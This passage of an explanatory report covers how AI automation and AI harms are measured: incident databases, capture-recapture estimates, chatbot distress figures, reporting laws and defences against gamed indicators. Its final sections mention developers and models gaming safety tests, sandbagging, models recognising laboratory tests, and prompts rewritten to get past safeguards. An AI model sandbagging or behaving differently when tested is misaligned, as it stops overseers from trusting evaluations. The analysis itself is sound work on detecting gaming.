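An AI company can benefit whether its estimate of automation is too high or too low. High figures help it sell products and attract staff and investors. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic published its figures on code while preparing to go public. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were all joining the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. A company has the opposite motive when a high figure could trigger costly safeguards or government intervention. Both motives can exist within one company. Anthropic used its survey of 16 people to rule out a dangerous level of automation, and its poll of 130 to support a public claim that AI was greatly speeding up its work. The answers don't contradict each other, since a model can make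 researchers much faster without being able to replace one.

Companies may also disclose less. Sarma and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which each laboratory hesitates to share automation figures that its competitors keep secret. They expect outsiders' estimates from indirect signs to be far less reliable. Giving an outside evaluator access only partly solves this. In the October assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

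### Comprehension audits

Even accurate metrics do not establish how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes this objection to Chan and colleagues' proposals and suggests testing whether people still understand the research they approve. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" requires a person to approve the result, but not to understand it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

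In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. Together they must thoroughly understand its design, what the code does and how they carried out the work, and be familiar with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the field could. If they fail, they stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they have corrected the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases.

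Auditors can examine only a sample of a company's projects. If people don't understand 10 percent of the projects, 20 random audits have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that people don't understand. If the share is 1 percent, the chance falls to 18 percent. Audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single dangerous project.

Bodkin and colleagues' analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that output had grown while human review comments per line of code had declined. Comments are only a proxy for attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing. The audits can also be gamed. A team could have an AI system coach it the evening before, but this would do less harm than most gaming because people who study their own code to pass will understand it better. A greater danger is that a team learns to give fluent answers about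 work it has not checked. The auditor would need enough time and expertise to notice this, and companies would have to accept a rule that lets an outsider stop their work.

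## Incident counts and estimates of harm among users and workers

Harm that AI has already caused can be as hard to measure as harm it might cause later. Rejected job applicants rarely learn whether software made the decision. When someone dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, nobody can observe what would have happened without those conversations.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that a case must pass before it appears in a public database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise that AI played a part, and a record must survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of the cases that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 2 percent would pass all six.

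The share of harms that get reported depends on the kind of harm. A fatal self-driving car crash in the United States will almost certainly be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English could harm many residents without producing a single report. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many serious failures look like ordinary work, build up slowly and involve several systems and people, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

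### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles. Human editors check them and combine reports of the same event into one incident, which the database defines as an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents. Because 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of the submissions, the count depends partly on what a small group of people reads.

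The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could have caused harm; and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry, so a lawsuit filed a year after a death can look like a new incident. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older cases, so comparisons across that date are risky until it finishes.

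The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AIID's incidents by type and severity, so it is not an independent list. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes a pilot in which two experts separately rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was low.

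The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, which is more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. The gap reflects differences in how the two bodies collect and define cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses.

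Both databases depend on news coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose to American investors, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Figures for past years also change as contributors add older cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

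### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

A count can double because any one of them doubles. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents | Recorded incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
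| First year | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 200 | 2 |
| Second year, wider use | 200 million | 20 | 10% | 400 | 2 |
| Second year, more harmful systems | 100 million | 40 | 10% | 400 | 4 |
| Second year, more press attention | 100 million | 20 | 20% | 400 | 4 |

Dividing incident counts by usage shows when wider use explains the increase, but it can't distinguish more harmful systems from more attentive journalists, because both raise the recorded rate from 2 to 4. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Changes in the type of incident can help a little in separating the two explanations. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. More press attention to AI in general would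 not easily explain that pattern, although journalists' interests may have shifted from one subject to another.

Usage is also hard to define. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) considers self-driving cars the one area where the problem largely doesn't exist, because American regulators require crash reports and companies know how many miles their cars drive. In hiring, nobody counts the decisions that AI influences. In hospitals, one could divide the number of harms by the number of outputs from an AI system, clinical decisions it informed, or patient visits in which it was active. Suppose a hospital records ten harms, with a million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 5,000 visits. The rate is one per 100,000 outputs, one per 5,000 decisions or one per 500 visits. None of these rates shows whether AI caused the harms, which would require a comparison with similar patients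 treated without it.

### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

Two incomplete lists can reveal roughly how many cases are missing from both. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method, called capture-recapture, with an example from biology. Researchers catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the population.

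Suppose one database lists 200 AI incidents, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. A fifth of the second list (30 of 150) is also on the first, so the first list probably contains a fifth of all incidents. The estimated total is:

N = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, which leaves 680 on neither list. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. It also assumes that every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

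Researchers use capture-recapture to estimate the number of people in groups that avoid official attention. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) cites studies of sex workers in Nairobi and opiate users in Dublin and Barcelona. In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman used lists from the police, charities and other bodies to estimate that the United Kingdom had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery, which includes trafficking. The authorities knew of 2,744. Other researchers later argued that the estimate was unreliable, partly because the lists overlapped so little.

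The method can also estimate the size of the harm. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate the number of unreported deadly incidents at sea and the number of people who died in them.

### How press coverage distorts the estimate

AI incident databases draw on much of the same news, so a widely reported incident is likely to be on both lists, while an obscure one is likely to be missing from both. In the next example, there are actually 1,000 incidents, 200 of which the press has covered widely, and the lists are as long as before.

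| Incidents | True number | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered | 200 | 140 | 100 | 70 |
| Little covered | 800 | 60 | 50 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 74 |

Shared news sources have raised the overlap to 74, so the estimate is now 200 × 150 / 74, or about 405. This is less than half the true number, so the lists look more complete than they are.

An analyst who could tell the two groups apart could estimate them separately. The widely covered incidents give 140 × 100 / 70, or 200, and the others give 60 × 50 / 4, or 750, for a total of 950. But the second figure depends on only four incidents that appear on both lists, and it would be 1,000 with three or 600 with five. Adding a third list from a different kind of source, such as court records or hospital files, would help show how strongly the lists depend on each other. However many lists are used,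 the estimate will leave out incidents that have no chance of appearing on any of them, such as harms that nobody recognises.

Missed matches cause the opposite error. If an analyst recognises only 20 of the 30 shared cases in the original example, because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The OECD monitor's duplicate entries make such mistakes likely.

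No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite the method as a source of general principles, but in their main example they use database counts as a lower limit and estimate the total from other data. The MIT tracker can't serve as the second list that the method needs, since all its cases come from the AIID.

Researchers who combine incident databases often discard the record of which incidents appear in more than one, which they would need to estimate the total number. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and credits 1,143 to the OECD, 141 to a repository called AIAAIC and 47 to the AIID. These figures add up to 1,331, so each incident is credited to only one source and the overlap is unknown. A new European register combines 25,824 records from seven collections, but Heute's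 *Wenn KI versagt* notes that several records may describe the same event. Matching those records would be the first step towards an estimate.

### ChatGPT users in distress

Some harms are too private to appear often in the news, so measuring them requires surveys or company data. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15 percent of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. We can't multiply these weekly counts by 52 to get a yearly total, because many of the same people may be counted week after week.

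OpenAI worked with clinicians on guides that describe signs of distress and how the chatbot should respond. Automated classifiers use such descriptions to flag conversations. When clinicians graded the chatbot's responses, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Because the flagged conversations are so rare, a small error rate can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a classifier flags 0.15 percent of all users and catches 90 percent of those who are really at risk. The true share is about 0.16 percent, or 1.2 million people, if the classifier also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, but about 0.06 percent, or 450,000 people, if it wrongly flags one in 1,000. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could significantly affect its figures.

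Signs of distress do not show that ChatGPT caused it. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will include many people at risk. The conversations may have helped some of them and harmed others. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access to a chatbot. OpenAI's figure could also fall without users being any less distressed, for example if they stopped confiding in ChatGPT or if the company adopted a stricter definition of distress.

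Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's data to estimate how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it when American users sought support, which is closer to a measure of harm. They multiplied the 0.15 percent share by estimates of how many Americans used any chatbot. They then applied the rates of undesirable ChatGPT responses implied by OpenAI's own tests, which were about 60 percent until July 2025 and about 8 percent from October.

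| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% |
| Separate cases of suicide or self-harm found in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew. Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59 percent probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10 percent probability that harm per conversation had risen. The 60 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary conversations, because OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" ones. The estimates also apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, which is a weakness, especially for companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with them.

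Few comparable figures have appeared since. By May 2026 Google had not released one for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Anthropic researchers reported in January 2026 that about one in 1,300 Claude conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This figure is a share of conversations, not weekly users, and covers a different problem, so it does not show whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT.

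### The employment gap for young workers

Lost jobs rarely appear in incident databases. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 copy of the MIT tracker, in which only 24 of 1,498 incidents fell under socioeconomic and environmental harm. When a company hires fewer graduates than it otherwise would have, there is usually no event for a newspaper to report and no identifiable victim.

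Economists look for such effects in employment records instead. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University use data from ADP, which processes the pay of millions of Americans. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then track the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They mainly compare young workers in the most exposed occupations with those in the least exposed, adjusting for changes that affect a whole firm, such as falling sales. The employment gap between the two groups was 13 percent in the first version of their study in August 2025 and 19 percent in their update a year later.

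The 19 percent gap is the difference in employment between exposed occupations and the others, not the share of jobs that AI has eliminated. If employment falls from 100 to 90 in exposed occupations and grows from 100 to 111 in the others, the gap is 19 percent, but exposed occupations have shrunk by only 10 percent. Some of the young people missing from exposed occupations may have found work elsewhere. The title of the 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

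Remote work, which spread shortly before ChatGPT appeared, could have reduced the hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI even without AI. Many of these jobs, such as programming, can be done from home. Beginners learn a good deal from experienced colleagues sitting nearby, so an employer whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who need less training.

The Stanford economists tested the remote-work explanation in 2025 by leaving out occupations that people can easily do from home. They still found a gap, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. But the remaining occupations may not be typical of exposed jobs, and the test does not measure how much remote work contributes to the gap elsewhere. If AI is the main cause, the gap should be larger in firms that have adopted it than in similar firms that have not but whose staff work remotely just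 as much. If remote work is the main cause, young workers should also be doing worse in remote jobs that AI can't do.

### Penalties and confidential reports

Companies know the most about how their AI systems fail, but they have good reasons not to record it. A detailed record of a harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, as AIID founder Sean McGregor explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. Many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information without describing it as harm. A company that investigates its failures thoroughly may look worse, and face more lawsuits, than one that doesn't.

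American aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but their warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

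Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send NASA a confidential account of a mistake or a dangerous situation. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter before it shares the report. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it generally does not penalize someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

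The system reveals hazards well, but because reporting is voluntary, it is a poor measure of how common they are. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust the system more. US law separately requires airlines to report accidents and certain serious incidents, which gives a more reliable count of the worst events.

A few voluntary schemes of this kind exist for AI. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site run by the non-profit MITRE where companies can confidentially report attacks that target or use AI. McGregor suggests governments start with security incidents, since companies are already used to sharing information about software vulnerabilities. Starting there would be politically easier, but it would leave out most of the harm to chatbot users and workers.

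### What the new laws require

Reporting is becoming compulsory for some AI companies, but only for the most serious events.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents | Depends on the type of incident |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mainly providers | Serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to health or property | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
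| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic harm, dangerous security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI uses take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, so many reports about such uses are unlikely before then. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports will go to different European and national authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. California keeps individual reports confidential but must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

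California can fine a large developer for failing to report an incident, which, unlike a penalty for the incident itself, gives the developer a reason to disclose it. But the developer still decides at first whether an event is serious enough to count, much as an English ambulance service chooses which calls to class as life-threatening. Near misses are especially easy to leave out. In September 2026 Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at AI companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*).

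H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "accident", "hazard" and "misuse" and create a way to report incidents to the federal government, starting with voluntary reports. The OECD has also proposed a common reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Capture-recapture requires knowing when two reports describe the same event, which would be easier if several countries adopted the same form.

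## Ways to make indicators harder to game

A company that decides which of its incidents are serious enough to report has a reason to distort the count and an easy way to do it. Economists and statisticians have studied ways to change both, each of which has drawbacks. An authority can weaken the motive by attaching smaller rewards to the count, or it can make distortion harder, riskier or less useful.

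### Lower the stakes

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, a bonus makes the teacher work harder but also shifts effort towards whatever earns the bonus.

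An example with invented numbers shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a bonus leads a teacher to spend x more hours a month on tested skills and y more on untested ones than she otherwise would, where y can be negative. The change costs her, in dollars:

C = ½x² + ½y² + ½xy

The last term makes the tasks compete, because more work on one makes each extra hour on the other more tiring. If the school pays b dollars for each extra hour on tested skills, she adds hours until the next one costs her exactly b. Untested skills earn nothing, so she adjusts those hours until the next one costs her nothing:

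x + ½y = b

y + ½x = 0

The solution is x = 4b/3 and y = −x/2. A $12 bonus therefore leads the teacher to spend 16 more hours on tested skills and 8 fewer on untested ones. In the table, each hour on tested skills is assumed to be worth $12 to the school, and the teacher's cost is subtracted from the value of the change.

| Value of an hour on untested skills | Best bonus | Net gain with the best bonus | Net gain with a $12 bonus |
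|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12 | $96 | $96 |
| $12 | $6 | $24 | $0 |
| $24 | $0 | $0 | −$96 |

In the bottom row, the school should pay no bonus, even though it measures the tested skills perfectly. In the other two rows, measurement error would lower the best bonus further, because a teacher who dislikes risk wants compensation for pay that depends partly on luck.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that fixed pay is best when a worker doesn't mind how to split time between a measured and an unmeasured task, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. Any bonus on the measured task would then make the worker abandon the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why homeowners, who can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time.

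The evidence they cite fits the model but doesn't test it directly. For example, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Lowering the stakes also reduces the honest effort people put into what the indicator does capture. England's slowest ambulance services improved a great deal under heavy pressure, and they might have improved less under a gentler target.

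Dividing the work can partly avoid this drawback. In the model, the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with weaker rewards. By the same reasoning, an AI company could reward its engineers for benchmark scores but pay the staff who test for dangerous abilities a fixed salary that doesn't depend on release dates.

### Hide the weights

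An authority that wants to keep the stakes high can hide how it will weigh the measures. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, because candidates who don't know which part of a subject will come up have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows when this approach works.

In one model, a worker finds one of two tasks easier, and the employer wants both done but doesn't know which is easier for the worker. The employer can offer a choice of published pay formulas, each a fixed sum plus a set rate for each task. No such choice gets workers to put effort into both tasks regardless of which one they find easier. The employer can instead let a coin toss decide which task earns the higher rate, and reveal the result only after the work is done.

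Suppose a worker has enough energy to produce 10 units of the easier task, each unit of the harder task takes 25 percent more effort, and the coin toss decides which task pays $1 a unit. Doing only the easier task earns $10 or nothing, an average of $5. Producing equal amounts of both guarantees $4.44. A worker who dislikes risk enough will accept the lower average and do both tasks, but one who doesn't mind risk will do only the easier task, so the coin toss will have achieved nothing.

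Ederer and colleagues find that hiding the weights works best when the worker strongly dislikes risk and only slightly prefers one task, when the employer badly needs both tasks done, and when measurement errors are small or closely correlated. Hiding them is a mistake if the employer already knows which task the worker finds harder, because publishing a higher rate for that task solves the problem more cheaply. The employer also has to pay for the risk that hidden weights create. The comparison covers only simple formulas, and Ederer and colleagues note that a complicated published formula could in principle do better.

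The magazine U.S. News published the exact weights it used to rank American law schools. Some schools then cut full-time enrolment to raise their median entrance scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent" about its method.

Secrecy conflicts with accountability because an organisation can't contest a penalty under a rule it can't see. The public also can't tell whether the authority chose the weights afterwards to protect a favourite. In Ederer and colleagues' model, letting the employer pick the weights after seeing the results does at least as well as a coin toss, but in practice it leaves the most room for favouritism. Bevan and Hood accepted some of this drawback when they called for more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals "at the expense of transparency".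 A regulator could reduce the conflict by publishing the possible weights in advance and drawing lots in public once the data are in, which would let anyone check the result without letting organisations prepare for it.

An AI leaderboard that lets a company test many model variants privately could not keep the weights in its scoring rule secret for long. A company with 27 scores to compare, as Meta had on Arena, could estimate much of the rule.

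### Audit at random

Random checks let an authority publish its rules and still create uncertainty. They deter gaming if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

p × F > g

Here p is the probability of detection, F the penalty and g the gain from gaming. To find p, multiply the chance of an audit by the chance that the auditor recognises the gaming. If a regulator audits one AI developer in five each year and auditors recognise half of the gaming at the developers they audit, p is 10 percent. Only a penalty above $500 million would then deter a developer that would gain $50 million by understating a model's dangerous abilities.

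Existing fines are often too small to deter gaming. If 10 percent of violations are detected, California's maximum fine of $1 million deters a company only when it stands to gain less than $100,000. The European Union's maximum is 3 percent of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. At the same detection rate, that is enough to deter gaming that would earn the company up to €60 million.

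Raising the fine doesn't always deter gaming. A start-up can't pay more than it owns, and a regulator may hesitate to impose a fine that would ruin a company, which lets the company ignore the threat. Losing permission to release models, the penalty in Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits, could cost a large company far more than a capped fine. Some gaming breaks no rule, so it carries no penalty, and some, such as careful sandbagging, can be almost impossible to detect. Predictable audits have little effect on what organisations do the rest of the time. In England, for example, hospitals brought in extra staff while the government was measuring them.

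There is some experimental evidence that outside checks change results. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, a paper on test manipulation by teachers, describes work by Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco on Italian primary schools. The authorities randomly assigned external monitors to schools, and to classes within them, to administer the exam and collect the results. Pupils in monitored classes gave fewer correct answers, which suggests that teachers without a monitor had been helping pupils or had failed to prevent copying.

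### Look for traces

Auditors can do better than chance if they can use the data to decide where to look. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) combined two kinds of evidence to search for cheating by teachers in Chicago's public schools. They used every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standard test from 1993 to 2000.

The first was an unusual rise and fall in scores. If a teacher changes the answers, pupils don't learn anything, so their scores should jump in one year and barely grow, or even drop, in the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked all classes by their average gain and calculated:

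score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class at the 95th percentile for gains this year and the 10th next year scores 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)², or 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might instead be at the 95th percentile and then the 50th, which gives 0.95² + (1 − 0.50)², or 1.15.

The second kind of evidence was suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures of these:

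- how unlikely it was that several pupils would give the same block of answers to consecutive questions by chance
- how similar the pupils' answers were across the whole test
- whether that similarity was concentrated in certain questions
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total score

Either kind of evidence can have an innocent explanation. In classes unlikely to have cheated, the two were almost unrelated, but in suspect classes they tended to occur together. This let Jacob and Levitt estimate how common cheating was without choosing an arbitrary cut-off. They found serious cheating in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many moderate cases when they tested it by altering answers themselves. It also couldn't detect subtler help, such as extra time.

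After Chicago gave its school tests more weight in 1996, cheating by teachers rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. It was less common in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to alter two different exams.

In the strongest check on the method, the researchers and the school system retested more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002 under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) reports that scores fell steeply in the classes that the method had identified as likely cheaters. Classes whose large gains the method had attributed to good teaching kept those gains, as did randomly selected classes.

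A retest is also needed to protect honest teachers who are wrongly flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 teachers cheat, and a method catches 60 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 30 cheaters and about 10 honest teachers, so about a quarter of the accusations will be false.

AI models leave similar traces, which the Dreadnode audit looked for in the records of cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.2's success on programming tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible resembles the results of the Chicago pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Evaluators can retest models with new questions of equal difficulty. But developers can read published detection methods, and a careful cheat can avoid the known signs, just as a teacher could change answers to different questions for different pupils.

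### Anticipate the response

An authority can allow for gaming when it sets a rule, instead of looking for it afterwards. Moritz Hardt and colleagues named this problem strategic classification in 2016. In their model, an institution publishes a rule for accepting candidates, and each candidate changes their features if acceptance is worth the money or effort required. The institution therefore chooses the rule that will work best after everyone has reacted.

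Suppose acceptance is worth $30,000 to every candidate, each faked point costs $10,000, and the institution wants people whose honest score is 60 or more. If the pass mark is 60, candidates at 57 or above will fake any points they lack. If the pass mark is raised to 63, candidates at 60 can reach it for $30,000, but those at 59 would have to spend $40,000, which is more than acceptance is worth to them. The higher mark therefore admits the candidates the institution wants.

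The drawback is that deserving candidates now have to fake up to three points each. The rule also works only if faking costs everyone about the same. A candidate who can fake points for $5,000 each can get in with an honest score of 57, while one who has to pay $30,000 each will fail with an honest score of 61. So a regulator that tightens a threshold because it expects gaming can penalise the developers that don't game the indicator.

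A better solution is to reward features that people can change only by really improving. Suppose an hour of study adds two points to both a pupil's exam and homework marks. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds three points to the exam alone, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework alone. If only the exam counts, cheating on it raises the pupil's mark more than studying does. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study raises the average by 2 points and an hour of either kind of cheating raises it by only 1.5. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2019 when a scoring rule can make honest effort the best strategy in such cases. In this example, equal weighting no longer favours study if either kind of cheating adds more than four points an hour.

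An authority has to know what causes what to tell the two kinds of feature apart, and surrogate endpoints in medicine present the same difficulty. A developer can easily change the length and friendliness of an AI model's answers without making them more useful. A low cheating rate can also be easy to achieve, as the effect of adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions on CheatBench showed. Solving varied tasks that the developer has never seen is much harder to fake.

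### Use several indicators

When an authority has several indicators, it can average them or require each one to pass. An average lets a strong result make up for a weak one. An AI system that scores 95 on four safety measures and 20 on the fifth averages 80, so it would pass a threshold of 60 despite failing one measure. Averaging also lets a developer focus its gaming on whichever indicator is easiest to raise.

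*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. For high-risk uses, the lowest score would decide whether an operator may use the system. Where human safety is at stake, the lower bound of each score's confidence interval would also have to pass. Low-risk administrative uses could rely on a weighted average instead. This is a single author's blueprint, and it depends on whether quantities such as alignment can be measured on such a scale.

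Requiring a system to pass every test can make gaming harder, but it also causes more safe systems to fail. If a safe system has a 95 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77 percent chance of passing them all. A gamer with a 50 percent chance of faking each test would pass all five about 3 percent of the time. But if one trick works on every test, the gamer's chance is back to 50 percent.

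Shared weaknesses also make averages less reliable. If n indicators each have an error variance of 1 and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which the true value also has a variance of 1 and the observed score is 3.

| Number of indicators | Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected true value |
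|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.66 |

Two indicators with independent errors are more useful than a hundred whose errors are closely correlated. Combining measures that fail for different reasons therefore helps, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspections and European regulators do with road tests of cars. If a model can recognise laboratory tests, running more of them adds little, but records of its actual use could show whether it behaves differently outside them.

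Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for risks their designers already knew about, mostly with fixed prompts. A developer could improve a model's results on many of these benchmarks at once by training it to handle such prompts, without making it safer in situations nobody had foreseen. Another 33 search for new versions of known problems, for example by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets past the model's safeguards. Only two look for entirely unexpected behaviour. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark list the risks it leaves out, but only 72 of the 210 do, so a regulator who combines several may not know whether they all miss the same risk.
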